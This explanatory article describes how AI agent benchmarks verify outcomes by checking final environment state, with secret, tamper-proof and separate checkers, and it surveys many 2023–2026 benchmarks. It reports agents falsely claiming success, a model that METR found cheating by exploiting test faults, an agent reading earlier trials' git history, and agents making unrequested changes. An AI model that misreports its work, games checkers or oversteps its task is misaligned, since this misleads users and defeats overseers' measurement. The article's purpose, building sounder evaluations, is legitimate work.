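# Final-state verification and exact reset in tests of AI agents

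## How an agent test produces a verdict

Final-state verification is a method of scoring tests of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks such as booking a flight, editing a spreadsheet or repairing a server. After the agent stops, a program examines the databases, files and applications that the agent could have changed, and returns pass or fail based on their state. The agent's own account of its work has little or no effect on the verdict. Final-state verification depends on exact reset, in which the evaluator restores the same starting conditions before each new attempt so that earlier attempts neither help nor hinder it. Without a reset, a record in a database might have been there before the agent began, so it would not be evidence of what the agent did.

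Final-state verification became common through four benchmarks (published sets of test tasks) from 2023 and 2024. Many earlier environments had compared the text of an agent's actions with a reference sequence, and so marked down an agent that reached the goal by another route. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and checked whether the agent had achieved the goal there. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to whole desktop computers, with 369 tasks and a checking script for each. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applied it to customer service at a shop and an airline. AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, and according to *ProST* (2025), a task passes if the final database satisfies a set of handwritten assertions.

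Platforms from 2026 work the same way. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone whose entire state a program can read and restore as structured text. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks across desktop, mobile and web systems. It scores each run with the formula R(τ) = g(s_T), where τ is the whole run, s_T is the state of the environment at the end, and g is the task's own checking program. The score R therefore depends only on the state in which the run ends.

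### The parts of a test

In an invented example, an online shop's database holds two orders and the store credit of a customer named Ana. The agent's task is to return order 17 and add 40 to Ana's store credit.

| Row | Starting state | Expected final state |
|---|---|---|
| Order 17 | delivered | returned |
| Order 18 | delivered | delivered |
| Ana's store credit | 0 | 40 |

A task consists of an instruction to the agent and a success criterion, which the agent normally cannot see. The starting column is the baseline, the declared starting state to which every attempt should return. A baseline can be far larger than three rows. For OSWorld, Xie and colleagues start from a snapshot, a stored copy of a virtual computer's complete condition, then download files and open applications until the machine looks like one somebody was already working on. Some evaluators also run the checking program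 on the starting state. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) uses a check before the run to guard against tasks that would pass with no action from the agent, and the framework in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) drops any starting configuration in which the work is already complete.

The language model in an agent only produces output. Separate software, the host (also called a harness or scaffold), calls the model, passes on its tool calls, keeps the log and determines when to stop. A good model may do badly in a poor host, so *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the model and host together.

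The agent reaches the environment through the host. The environment is everything the agent can read or change during the task, including databases, files, applications, services and processes. The agent rarely sees all of it. Agents in MobileGym receive only screenshots, while the researchers can read the data behind the screen. A τ-bench agent can consult the database only by calling tools. Hidden state is the part of the environment's condition that the agent's observations do not show. In the shop, this might be a queue of payments awaiting processing.

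The endpoint is the moment when the evaluator stops asking the agent for actions. An OSWorld run ends when the agent issues DONE or FAIL, or uses up its steps (15 in the original experiments). In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer and ends the conversation. In conversations, a message to the customer can look like a closing statement. The test in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) therefore ends only on a separate signal to a reserved recipient that never replies, so that a question cannot end the run before the customer has heard it.

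Next, a program called the checker inspects the environment and returns the verdict, pass or fail. Other works call this program a verifier, evaluator, oracle or grader. Some preparation may come first. For example, OSWorld's software saves open files or reopens applications, copies the relevant data out of the virtual machine, and then executes the task's script. In the shop, the checker could read the three rows and compare them with the expected ones, though there are other ways to compare states. A run can also end without a verdict. *SWE-Residual* (2026) counts a failure only if the checker executed its tests and returned a result, so a score of zero caused by broken infrastructure does not count against the agent.

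Finally, the reset returns the environment to the baseline, and the next trial begins. A trial is one attempt at one task, which the evaluator counts as one observation. MobileGym resets its simulator before each task. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark that spans phones, computers and smart-home devices, configures its devices at the start and cleans up after scoring. Residue is anything from an earlier trial that is still present when a later one begins. Anthropic found residue in its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history (the record of changes to a code repository) from previous trials.

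The shop task can depart from this sequence in four ways that matter later:

1. The agent reports success but wrote nothing to the database.
2. The agent returns order 17 and credits Ana, and it also cancels order 18.
3. The agent requests the credit, but the shop puts it in a queue and it arrives after the endpoint.
4. The reset restores both orders but leaves Ana's credit at 40, so the next trial starts from a state that is not the baseline.

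The cancellation of order 18 is a side effect, a change the agent made that the task did not call for. Wu and colleagues found unexpected changes of state in 4.7% to 14.5% of episodes, depending on the model, and Shen and colleagues describe an agent that submitted the same bank transfer twice. The leftover credit is the evaluator's fault, not the agent's, and it affects the next trial.

### Three kinds of evidence

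To check whether Ana got her money, an evaluator can look at the agent's final reply, the log of its actions, or the final state of the environment.

The reply is easy to read, but it is only the agent's claim about what happened. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *HINTBench* (2026) gives similar cases, including an order that remains in draft while the agent tells the user that it has gone through. The nine models that Wu and colleagues tested wrongly declared completion in 15.9% to 39.6% of episodes. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 58.8% of episodes and wrongly declared completion in 34.0%, so it presented roughly four in five of its failures as finished work.

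Agents' reports are also unreliable in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). A report can misdescribe a test or a technical cause even when the work is sound, so this figure is not a rate of false success. In one case, though, the agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code had discarded every command after finding that each began with a comment.

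An agent can also reach the goal without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) distinguishes the two in embodied agents, which move about and handle objects. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the required state in 399 episodes but never reported success in 201 of them, usually continuing to navigate instead. An evaluator who relied on its replies would have missed about half of its successes.

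Some tasks only ask the agent for information. If a customer asks when she last bought shampoo, the database should not change, and the evaluator has to check the agent's answer. The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* take the answer to such a question from the agent's final message and compare it with the correct one. Yao and colleagues check both the database and the reply. They multiply two factors, one that is 1 if the final database matches the expected one and another that is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, so failing either check makes the whole score zero.

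The log is better evidence of conduct. In the first shop variant, it would contain no call that writes to the database, which alone would contradict the agent's report. But a log records what happened at the time of each call, and the world may change afterwards. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested this by modifying a task in which the agent must repair a database. An added outside process brought the fault back about once per second, so no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 episodes, the agent reported the fault resolved. Each report followed a test write that had succeeded in the short interval before the fault returned, so the log showed a success and the agent had some reason for its confidence. The outcome checks failed all 11 episodes. On the unmodified task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly.

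Some evaluators choose to rely on the log because a real environment takes a lot of work to build. AppWorld needed about 60,000 lines of code for its engine and 40,000 for the benchmark, over 14 months. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal (2026) instead use one language model to infer the final state from the complete record of conversation and tool calls, and another to judge whether the goal is met. They report more than 90% agreement between the judge and human experts. However, language models also simulate the tools, so there is no independent database to check the log against.

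State is the most direct evidence that the order was returned and the credit was issued. It can be something other than database rows. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking whether an agent sent an email by reading a mock mail server's log, which belongs to the environment and not the host, rather than asking the model. State can also differ from what appears on the screen. Shen and colleagues list, among the common failures of current agents, cases where the interface looks correct but the agent never saved the change in the form the checker expects.

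The final state does not record the path that led to it. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass in τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful episode. For example, an agent might return an item without the explicit confirmation that the shop's policy requires, and the database would look the same as if it had obtained it. An event may also leave no trace in the final state. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), a planted payload left a marker file when an agent triggered it. In one trial the agent later deleted the marker, and in another it overwrote the marker with a summary of its task. Only an independent history of the file system could still establish what had happened.

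### Deterministic checkers, environments and agents

A checker is deterministic if it always returns the same verdict for the same state. A script that compares three rows with three expected values is deterministic. A language model acting as judge may not be, because it can give a different answer on a second reading. The original WebArena used GPT-4 to decide whether some free-form answers meant the same as the reference answer. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) relies on WebArena-Verified, a later release with audited tasks and deterministic evaluators. A deterministic checker can still be wrong, for example if it always reads order 18 when it should read order 17.

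An environment is deterministic if the same action in the same state always produces the same next state. The τ-bench database is deterministic, but the simulated customer is not. In *AgentMercury* (2026), which builds simulated business services, both the starting state and the effects of actions are reproducible, so an evaluator can rebuild the final state from the list of actions and score it again without rerunning the agent.

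Agents are usually not deterministic, because a language model samples its output. Two trials from the same baseline can proceed differently, so evaluators run more than one.

Queue timing can change a verdict even when the agent and the checker behave consistently, so it is easy to blame the wrong component. Suppose the agent makes identical calls in two trials of the shop task, but the credit leaves the queue just before the endpoint in the first trial and just after it in the second. The first trial passes and the second fails because the deterministic checker received two different states.

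## Why the checker is kept apart from the agent and its host

An evaluator can trace a failed trial to the agent or to the host only if the checker depends on neither. A checker is independent when it meets three conditions:

- Secrecy: the agent cannot read the expected values or the checking code.
- Integrity: neither the agent nor the host can change the verdict or the evidence behind it.
- Separate channel: the checker reads the environment itself and does not rely on the host's log.

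A checker can meet one condition and fail another. The shop task shows what each one protects against.

### Secrecy

The agent knows most of the expected final state from its instruction, which is to return the order and add the credit, but it should not learn how the checker tests for that state. An agent that knew the checker looked at only three rows could make those rows correct and neglect everything else in the shop. Secrecy matters more when the task is to find information. If Ana wants to know when she last bought shampoo, an agent that can read the expected date can copy it without searching her orders.

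Test designers hide this material in several ways. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing physics simulations for graphics processors, runs the agent under a user account that has no permission to open the reference solutions or the evaluators. This works as long as the operating system enforces the permissions. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which models build AI agents, leaves the evaluator's code out of the agent's container (an isolated part of a computer with its own files). *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) also keeps its hidden checks out of the container, but it isolates only the files. The container needs a network connection to call the model, so the agent could in principle reach material outside.

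Hiding the expected values is harder when the checker has to run inside the page the agent is looking at. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,910 short web tasks, each centred on one interface component such as a date picker or a slider. In one task, a page shows three similar tables, and the agent must filter only the Invoices table to late payments in euros, then click that table's Apply button. The checking code runs in the page as JavaScript.

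An agent may see the page as a screenshot, as the tree of labels that browsers provide for screen readers, or as the DOM, the browser's structured representation of the page. Guan and colleagues keep the target values and success conditions in private variables of the page's code, which none of these views expose. They also remove the labels that developers add for testing and use a scanner to confirm that none remain on any page. A success banner appears only after the agent has reached the correct state, so it cannot help the agent get there.

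This gives ComponentBench secrecy, and a separate channel because the checker reads the component's live state rather than a log. Its integrity is weaker. An agent that can only look, click and type cannot reach the private variables, but one that could run code in the page might interfere with a checker running there.

A published benchmark can hardly be kept completely secret, since its checking code may be online or in the model's training data. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, therefore assume that the agent knows how the evaluator will grade its work. They keep secret only the hidden test data, such as the expected answers, and the random seed for the test inputs. Otherwise, they rely on protecting the evaluation from tampering.

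### Integrity

The agent is supposed to change the shop's database, so integrity here means that it can change the records only in the ways the task allows. If it could write directly to the orders table, it could mark order 17 as returned without starting a return. The agent must not be able to change the expected values or the verdict at all. If the shop's database also held the expected credit, the agent could change that figure from 40 to 0 and pass the check without paying Ana.

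In *AppSci-Bench*, the evaluator saves the agent's files and halts its container before the evaluation environment starts, so the agent cannot act during scoring. The *GPUPhysBench* host rebuilds each submitted program in a clean directory and ignores any compiled version the agent left behind.

Programming tasks are more difficult. To see whether the agent's code works, the evaluator usually has to run it, and the code can go on acting after the agent has stopped. SplitBench, the framework that Houlamy and colleagues built, therefore divides the work among three places:

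1. The agent writes its solution in one environment.
2. A fresh environment runs the solution on the test inputs and returns the outputs.
3. A trusted program outside both environments holds the expected answers and compares the outputs with them.

In one task, the agent extends a small programming language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2] gives every second letter. The test environment runs the expression and returns the output. Only the outside program has the answer, "ace". Code that took over the test environment could return any text, but it would still have to return the right letters to pass. The outside program does not accept a bare report of success, except in regression tests, which check that older features still work.

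Agents have interfered with scoring or looked for the scorer's answers. METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, observed this in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same host.

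METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it treated those runs. Counting them as failures, its standard method, gave 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Better separation would have removed some of this uncertainty but probably not all of it, because a final state does not always show whether the agent used a forbidden strategy to reach it.

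### The host and the separate channel

The checker should also be separate from the host. Although the host gains nothing from a high score, its errors can mislead the agent and distort the log. *MedicalHarness* (2026) notes that a host controls what the model sees, executes its actions and ends the run. Each of these functions can go wrong in the shop.

Suppose the shop rejects Ana's credit, but the host doesn't pass on the error message. The agent reports success, the log contains no error, and Ana has no money. Or suppose the request for the credit times out after the shop has processed it, and the host automatically sends it again. The log may show one credit while the database has two, leaving Ana with 80 instead of 40. In both cases, the agent's report and the log indicate success. A checker with its own connection to the database finds the wrong balance each time and fails both trials.

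The host may also end the run after the return but before the credit. The trial then fails, which is a fair result for that agent in that host. But if the host also checked the result, it could count the work as finished because it had ended the run.

Evaluators also keep the checker separate because they often want to compare a model's performance in different hosts, and the differences can be large. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized host and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On 15 retail tasks in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the host's strategy for prompting the model lowered GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a host that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark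 and 73.4% with the full one, so the score depended partly on how well the host was connected to the benchmark.

Hosts can change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across hosts. Agreement was 0.852 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark and only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the lower figure is very uncertain (the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577).

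If each host marked its own runs, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the agents' work or from the marking. A single checker marks every run the same way. ComponentBench uses the same checker and end condition for every way of viewing the page. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of tasks when it received the tree of labels along with the screenshot, and 48.9% when it had only the screenshot and had to act through screen coordinates. That difference must come from what the agent could see and do.

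### How often claims and outcomes differ

A separate channel is useful because agents' reports and logs can be wrong. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent claimed to have completed the work in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs. By model, the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

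In telecom tasks, the figure was only 3%. The simulated customer in those tasks can independently check the system's state, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one domain works this way, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

AppWorld's agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so their claims can be checked without interpreting their words. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8% had "success" written by the agent. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always wrote "success" on finishing.

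Advani then tested whether a language model could find the false claims by reading the record of the run. No judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones on τ²-bench, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. Chuang and colleagues reported agreement of more than 90% for their judge, but they measured agreement with human experts, not with a database, so the two results do not contradict each other.

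An agent can make false claims after a tool fails. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks around such failures in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. They fix the failure and the available evidence in advance so that they can compare the agent's report with what the evidence supported. False claims also appear in tests with simulated robots. In *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that failed any trial also claimed some successes that the simulator contradicted, and DeepSeek V3.1 claimed success in every trial.

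### ThinkingBox-Bench

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a false claim of this kind. A customer asks an AI travel agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. ThinkingBox is software for running such tasks, and ThinkingBox-Bench contains 507 of them, set in five fictional businesses: a retailer, an auto insurer, a travel company, an online bank and a consulting firm.

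For each trial, ThinkingBox starts new copies of the tool servers (the programs that hold the business's records and carry out tool calls) and loads the initial records. The agent talks to a simulated customer, who reveals details such as the booking reference only when asked. The agent can change records only through the tools the task permits. When the conversation ends, the evaluation software finds out what has changed by calling a reserved tool on each server, which the agent never sees.

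The task's test then compares the records with the expected ones, using rules explained in the next section. For the quiet room, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must be closed with the right resolution. A language model also checks whether the agent told the customer that the room was subject to availability.

The design is strong on secrecy, and it takes its evidence from the tool servers rather than the agent's conversation. But the same package contains both the host and the evaluation software, so the checker's separation from the host depends on the source of that evidence, not on who runs the code.

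Microsoft tested 12 models with 20 trials per task, or about 122,000 trials in all. The average pass rate ranged from 4.66% for Mistral-Large-3 to 65.36% for GPT-5.4. The repeated trials also show how consistent each model was:

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks with at least one pass in 20 | Tasks with 20 passes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% |
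| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 have almost the same average, but Kimi-K2.6 solved more tasks at least once, while Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its successes more reliably.

Microsoft also sorted the failed runs by their main cause. In 77.5% of them, a tool call failed or a lookup found nothing, and the agent did not recover. In 12.1%, the agent made a wrong change, and in 7.9% the problem was the reply. Only 2.5% were cases like the quiet room, where the agent looked things up but never attempted the change. These categories record where the work went wrong, so they do not measure how often the agent made false claims to the customer.

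### VIGIL's two scores

VIGIL, the framework introduced in *Done, But Not Sure*, scores the outcome and the agent's claim separately. An agent moves through a simulated house, seeing only through a camera at its own position. It must end each episode with a report, such as "success" or "fail", or "on" or "off" if the task was to check whether a lamp was on. A deterministic program compares the report with the simulator's hidden state.

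The score W is 1 if the final state of the world satisfies the task, and 0 otherwise. The score B also requires a correct report:

B = W × R

Here R is 1 if the agent ended the episode with a report that matches the hidden state, and 0 otherwise. The difference W − B, averaged over many episodes, is the share in which the agent achieved the goal but did not correctly report it. The researchers ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes. Four of them show how the scores can diverge:

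| Model | W | B | W − B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of tasks, but their B scores differ by 19.7 points, mainly because of InternVL3.5-38B's many missing reports, described earlier.

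An agent with a small gap can still make unreliable reports. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of episodes. Its gap is small partly because it completed few tasks and so had few successes to misreport. Across the ten models analyzed in detail, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress.

Which score to use depends on the question. *EmbodiExp* (2026), a study of how agents reuse experience, reports only W, which gives an agent credit for completing a task even if the agent doesn't say it did. B is more informative when a user will act on the agent's report.

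### StateAct's finish gate

Some agent systems include their own checker. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a host for long computer tasks with a "finish gate". When the main agent declares that it has finished, the host starts a fresh language model with only the original instruction and access to the machine. The host does not give this model the agent's history, plan or reasons for stopping, or any expected values. If the model finds something missing, it sends the agent back to fix it, up to three times. In one calendar import, the gate found only 8 of the 14 events in the calendar's saved data, although a downloaded file contained all 14.

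The gate has a separate channel because it reads the saved files, not the agent's account of them. Its integrity is only partial. The agent cannot persuade the gate to agree, and the host blocks the gate from editing files. But the gate runs inside the agent system, on a machine that the agent has been changing, and the host decides what to do with the gate's verdict. Secrecy hardly applies, because the gate has no expected values to hide.

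Without expected values, the gate is limited in what it can catch. StateAct ran on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld with longer tasks. The benchmark's own checker gave 79 of the results less than full marks. Of these, 76 reached the gate, which rejected 8. Most of the 68 it passed contained wrong values or mistakes in reasoning. The gate works from the same sources as the agent, so it often misreads them in the same way.

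The gate is still useful as part of the agent, because the share of fully successful tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1% without it. But it would make a poor scorer, since it passed 96 of the 108 tasks (89%), while the benchmark's checker scored 29 as fully successful.

### What separation costs

One objection to keeping the checker apart is that it makes tests less realistic. Microsoft says final-state evaluation works only if the benchmark controls the starting point and every way the state can change. In practice, such benchmarks use invented records, simulated customers and a limited set of tools, while in real businesses other staff and outside systems change the same data.

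Keeping the checker secret takes little realism away from a test, since a shop assistant does not receive an answer key either. The agent can still receive the ordinary feedback it would have at work. VIGIL added two signals that a physical robot would normally have, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. Gemini 3.1 Pro's W rose by 13.9 points and its B by 13.0. InternVL3.5-38B hardly changed, with W down 0.6 points and B up 1.5. Some of the failures therefore came from the missing feedback, which VIGIL could supply without revealing whether the task was complete.

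The other objection is the work involved, and SplitBench offers the best evidence on this. Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of two existing programming benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, and succeeded with 180. Language-model agents did the conversions at a median cost of about $10 per task. One agent rewrote how the evaluator grades each task, and another looked for ways to break the result. Each converted task had to pass the benchmark's own solution and fail an attempt that changed nothing. The converted tasks gave the same verdict as the original graders on 98.7% of agents' attempts.

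Most of the 22 tasks that did not convert needed more than a set of files, such as a running service, or set a target for speed. Real work often has these features, so the worry about realism is still partly justified. The 98.7% figure measures only how often the new verdicts match the old ones, which may be wrong, as a later section explains. The $10 covers only converting a task whose environment and tests already exist. Developers who start from nothing, as AppWorld's did, have far more work to do.

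## How a checker decides from hidden state

A checker with its own connection to the shop's database can read every row, including rows the agent never opened. It still needs a rule for turning those rows into a verdict. The rule has to detect both unfinished parts of the task and changes that nobody asked the agent to make.

### The pass rule

A run passes when every required condition holds in the final state and the difference between the starting state and the final state contains only permitted changes. As a formula:

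pass = 1 if c(s_T) is true for every c in C, and Δ(s_0, s_T) ⊆ P; otherwise pass = 0

Here s_0 is the starting state and s_T is the final state. C is the set of required conditions, Δ(s_0, s_T) is the set of all differences between the two states, and P is the set of permitted changes. Δ(s_0, s_T) ⊆ P means that every difference is permitted.

In the shop task, C contains two conditions: order 17 is returned, and Ana's store credit is 40. P contains two changes: order 17 goes from delivered to returned, and the credit goes from 0 to 40. Four runs show how the two halves of the rule work together:

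| What the agent did | Differences found | All conditions hold? | Only permitted changes? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | Order 17 returned; credit 0 to 40 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Completed the task and cancelled order 18 | The same two, and order 18 cancelled | Yes | No | Fail |
| Wrote nothing | None | No | Yes | Fail |
| Issued the credit twice | Order 17 returned; credit 0 to 80 | No | No | Fail |

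The run that cancelled order 18 did everything Ana asked for, so it breaks only the second half of the rule. The run that wrote nothing breaks only the first half, because it did no damage.

P usually has to be larger than this. A real shop would also store the time of the return, create a return slip with a new number and perhaps email Ana. These changes are neither goals nor damage. The evaluator cannot predict their exact values, so P has to describe them by type, for example "one new return slip for order 17, with any slip number". Without the word "one", an agent that filed the return three times would stay within P.

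The rule checks only the net difference between the initial and final states. If the agent cancels order 18 and then restores it, the row has the same value at the start and end, so the run passes unless the shop also keeps a history of each order. The rule also depends on a correct s_0. Suppose a faulty reset has left Ana's credit at 40, and the evaluator compares the final state with the declared baseline of 0. An agent that only returns order 17 would then pass, because the credit from an earlier trial would be counted as its own work.

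Benchmarks differ in how they specify C and P, and some leave out P altogether.

### Conditions on particular records

The simplest checker tests only C. It looks up the records that the task names and ignores the rest. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* uses checkers of this type on three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development, and ERPNext for accounts and stock. The checkers query ServiceNow and GitLab through their programming interfaces, and query ERPNext's database directly.

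This method accepts any route to the goal and doesn't require a list of harmless changes in advance, but it would pass the run that cancelled order 18. In a similar real case from the study, the task was to create a single problem record, but the agent created two, PRB0040003 and PRB0040004. The run passed because the checker only tested whether a matching record existed.

To find out how common such cases were, the researchers checked every request to change data in 2,911 runs of an agent working in a terminal and 2,914 runs of an agent with a fixed set of tools. On 200 tasks that each called for one new record, the terminal agent created a duplicate twice and the other agent never did. Among tasks that called only for information, the terminal agent made unrequested writes in 9 of 465, and the other agent in 2 of 466. On one of these tasks, which was to read the access token for a news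 feed, three of the four models tried to replace the token.

Checkers without P therefore made few visible mistakes on these tasks. The researchers expect side effects to matter more on harder benchmarks, where one write can trigger others. Their audit also covers requests, not the resulting state, and the two can differ considerably. The terminal agent sent two or more writes to the same address in 61.8% of its tasks, mostly as retries, and the platforms refused 31% of its attempts, so only a comparison of states would show what had changed.

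An evaluator can make this method stricter by also counting records. The condition "exactly one new problem record" would have failed the run with the duplicate, but it would not detect a change to another kind of record.

### Replaying a reference solution

τ-bench avoids listing conditions by computing the whole expected state. Yao and colleagues wrote a list of reference actions for each task. When the conversation ends, the evaluation code performs those actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left.

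The comparison uses a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a larger piece of data. Any change to the data almost certainly produces a different hash, so two databases with equal hashes can be treated as identical. The database part of the verdict is:

match = 1 if h(k(s_T)) = h(k(s*)); otherwise match = 0

Here s* is the state the reference actions produce, h is the hash function, and k puts a state into canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it down.

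The canonical form is necessary because a hash depends on the exact characters, and the same state can be written in several ways:

- order 17: returned; credit: 40
- credit: 40.0; order 17: returned

Both lines describe the same shop, but their hashes differ. A canonical form avoids this by putting the fields in a fixed order and writing each number in one way. It also sorts any list whose order has no meaning, such as the items in a parcel. Values that change from run to run, such as the time of an action or a randomly generated number, have to be fixed or left out. Leaving out too much can make the checker miss errors. If the canonical form omitted the payment card number, for example, a refund to the wrong card would produce the same hash as a correct one.

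Hash comparison accepts exactly one final state, so a run must make every change in the reference solution and no others. A run that cancels order 18 fails, as does one that makes any other stray change to the database, even if nobody foresaw that change.

The same strictness can cause a valid alternative to fail. Suppose the agent gives Ana her 40 as two credits of 20. Her balance is correct, but if the shop stores a row for each credit, the database has one more row than the reference and the run fails. The run also fails if the agent writes "changed her mind" as the reason for the return where the reference has "no longer wanted". Yao and colleagues reduce this risk by writing each instruction so that the shop's policy leaves only one correct outcome. This works when the tools offer few choices, such as a fixed list of reasons, but works badly when the agent has to compose text.

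Replaying also has weaknesses. Unequal hashes do not show where two databases differ, so finding out why a run failed also requires comparing the records. The reference actions go through the same tools as the agent's actions, so a faulty tool can produce the same wrong state on both sides, and the hashes will match. The reference solution may also be wrong, and the next section describes a fault that researchers found around τ-bench's reward function.

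### Tests over the changes

AppWorld's checkers compare the starting and final databases. Each task has its own unit tests, short programs that each check one fact. Some check that the agent made the intended changes, and others check that it caused no "collateral damage", AppWorld's term for unintended changes.

Tests of this kind for the shop might be:

1. Exactly one order changed, and it was order 17.
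2. Its new status is "returned".
3. Ana received new credits that add up to 40.
4. Nothing else changed except return slips and emails about order 17.

Test 1 detects that order 18 was cancelled. Test 3 accepts either one credit of 40 or two of 20, while a hash comparison would not accept both. A test writer can therefore check one part of the database strictly and allow variation in another.

The drawback is that someone has to think through each task. If test 4 did not allow for emails, the checker would fail every agent whose return triggered one. If it allowed any email, a message to the wrong customer would pass.

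A test that order 18 is still "delivered" will miss changes to any other order. Testing that no other order changed covers them all, including those the test's author never thought about.

### Comparing the whole environment

MobileGym extends the comparison to an entire simulated phone with 28 apps. Wu and colleagues divide its data into a layer of public content that the agent cannot alter, such as posts and products, and a layer of everything it can change, such as messages, orders and settings. The checker compares only the second layer, which keeps the comparison small while still covering every change the agent made.

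For each task, the developers specify the success conditions and the permitted changes. After the run, a program compares the starting and final states and reports any unpermitted change as an unexpected side effect. It therefore reports a message sent by mistake even if the task didn't involve messaging.

To write these specifications, developers decide what a task should achieve, and coding agents translate that into conditions and permitted changes. Automated tests cover success, failure, partial completion and side effects. A person then carries out every task by hand to see whether the checker accepts all reasonable ways of doing it. With this process, one developer added 30 tasks in about eight hours, although one task in five needed another round of corrections. The eight hours do not include building the apps, which took about 60 working days.

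The metric Unexpected Side Effects is the share of episodes with at least one change of this kind. Six of the nine models show that it does not simply fall as models get better:

| Model | Success rate | Unexpected Side Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 5.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 14.5% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 15.1% | 14.1% |
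| Step-GUI-4B | 12.9% | 7.6% |

Qwen3.6-Plus had the third-highest success rate of the nine models and the most side effects. UI-Venus and GUI-Owl succeeded about equally often, but GUI-Owl made unexpected changes in nearly twice as many episodes, a difference that success rates alone would have missed.

Wu and colleagues report side effects separately from the success rate, so the table does not show how many successful runs also did damage. When they train a model, they combine the two by multiplying the reward by 0.8 if a run reaches the goal but makes unexpected changes. Under the pass rule, that run would receive no reward. A small deduction seems reasonable for a harmless change of settings but not for money sent to the wrong person, and a single multiplier treats both the same.

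The comparison also covers only what the simulator represents. On a real phone, a payment may trigger a fraud check on the bank's computers. MobileGym has no such check unless a developer adds one, so comparing its states can't show whether an agent's payment would have triggered it.

### Tasks that pass with no action

An agent that does nothing leaves the final state equal to the starting state, s_0. The difference between them is empty, so it contains no forbidden changes, whatever P is. The agent therefore passes if every required condition already holds in s_0. A sound task needs at least one required condition that is false in s_0.

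*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* includes a check before the run to see whether the checker already returns a pass. If it does, a later pass would be no evidence that the agent had done anything.

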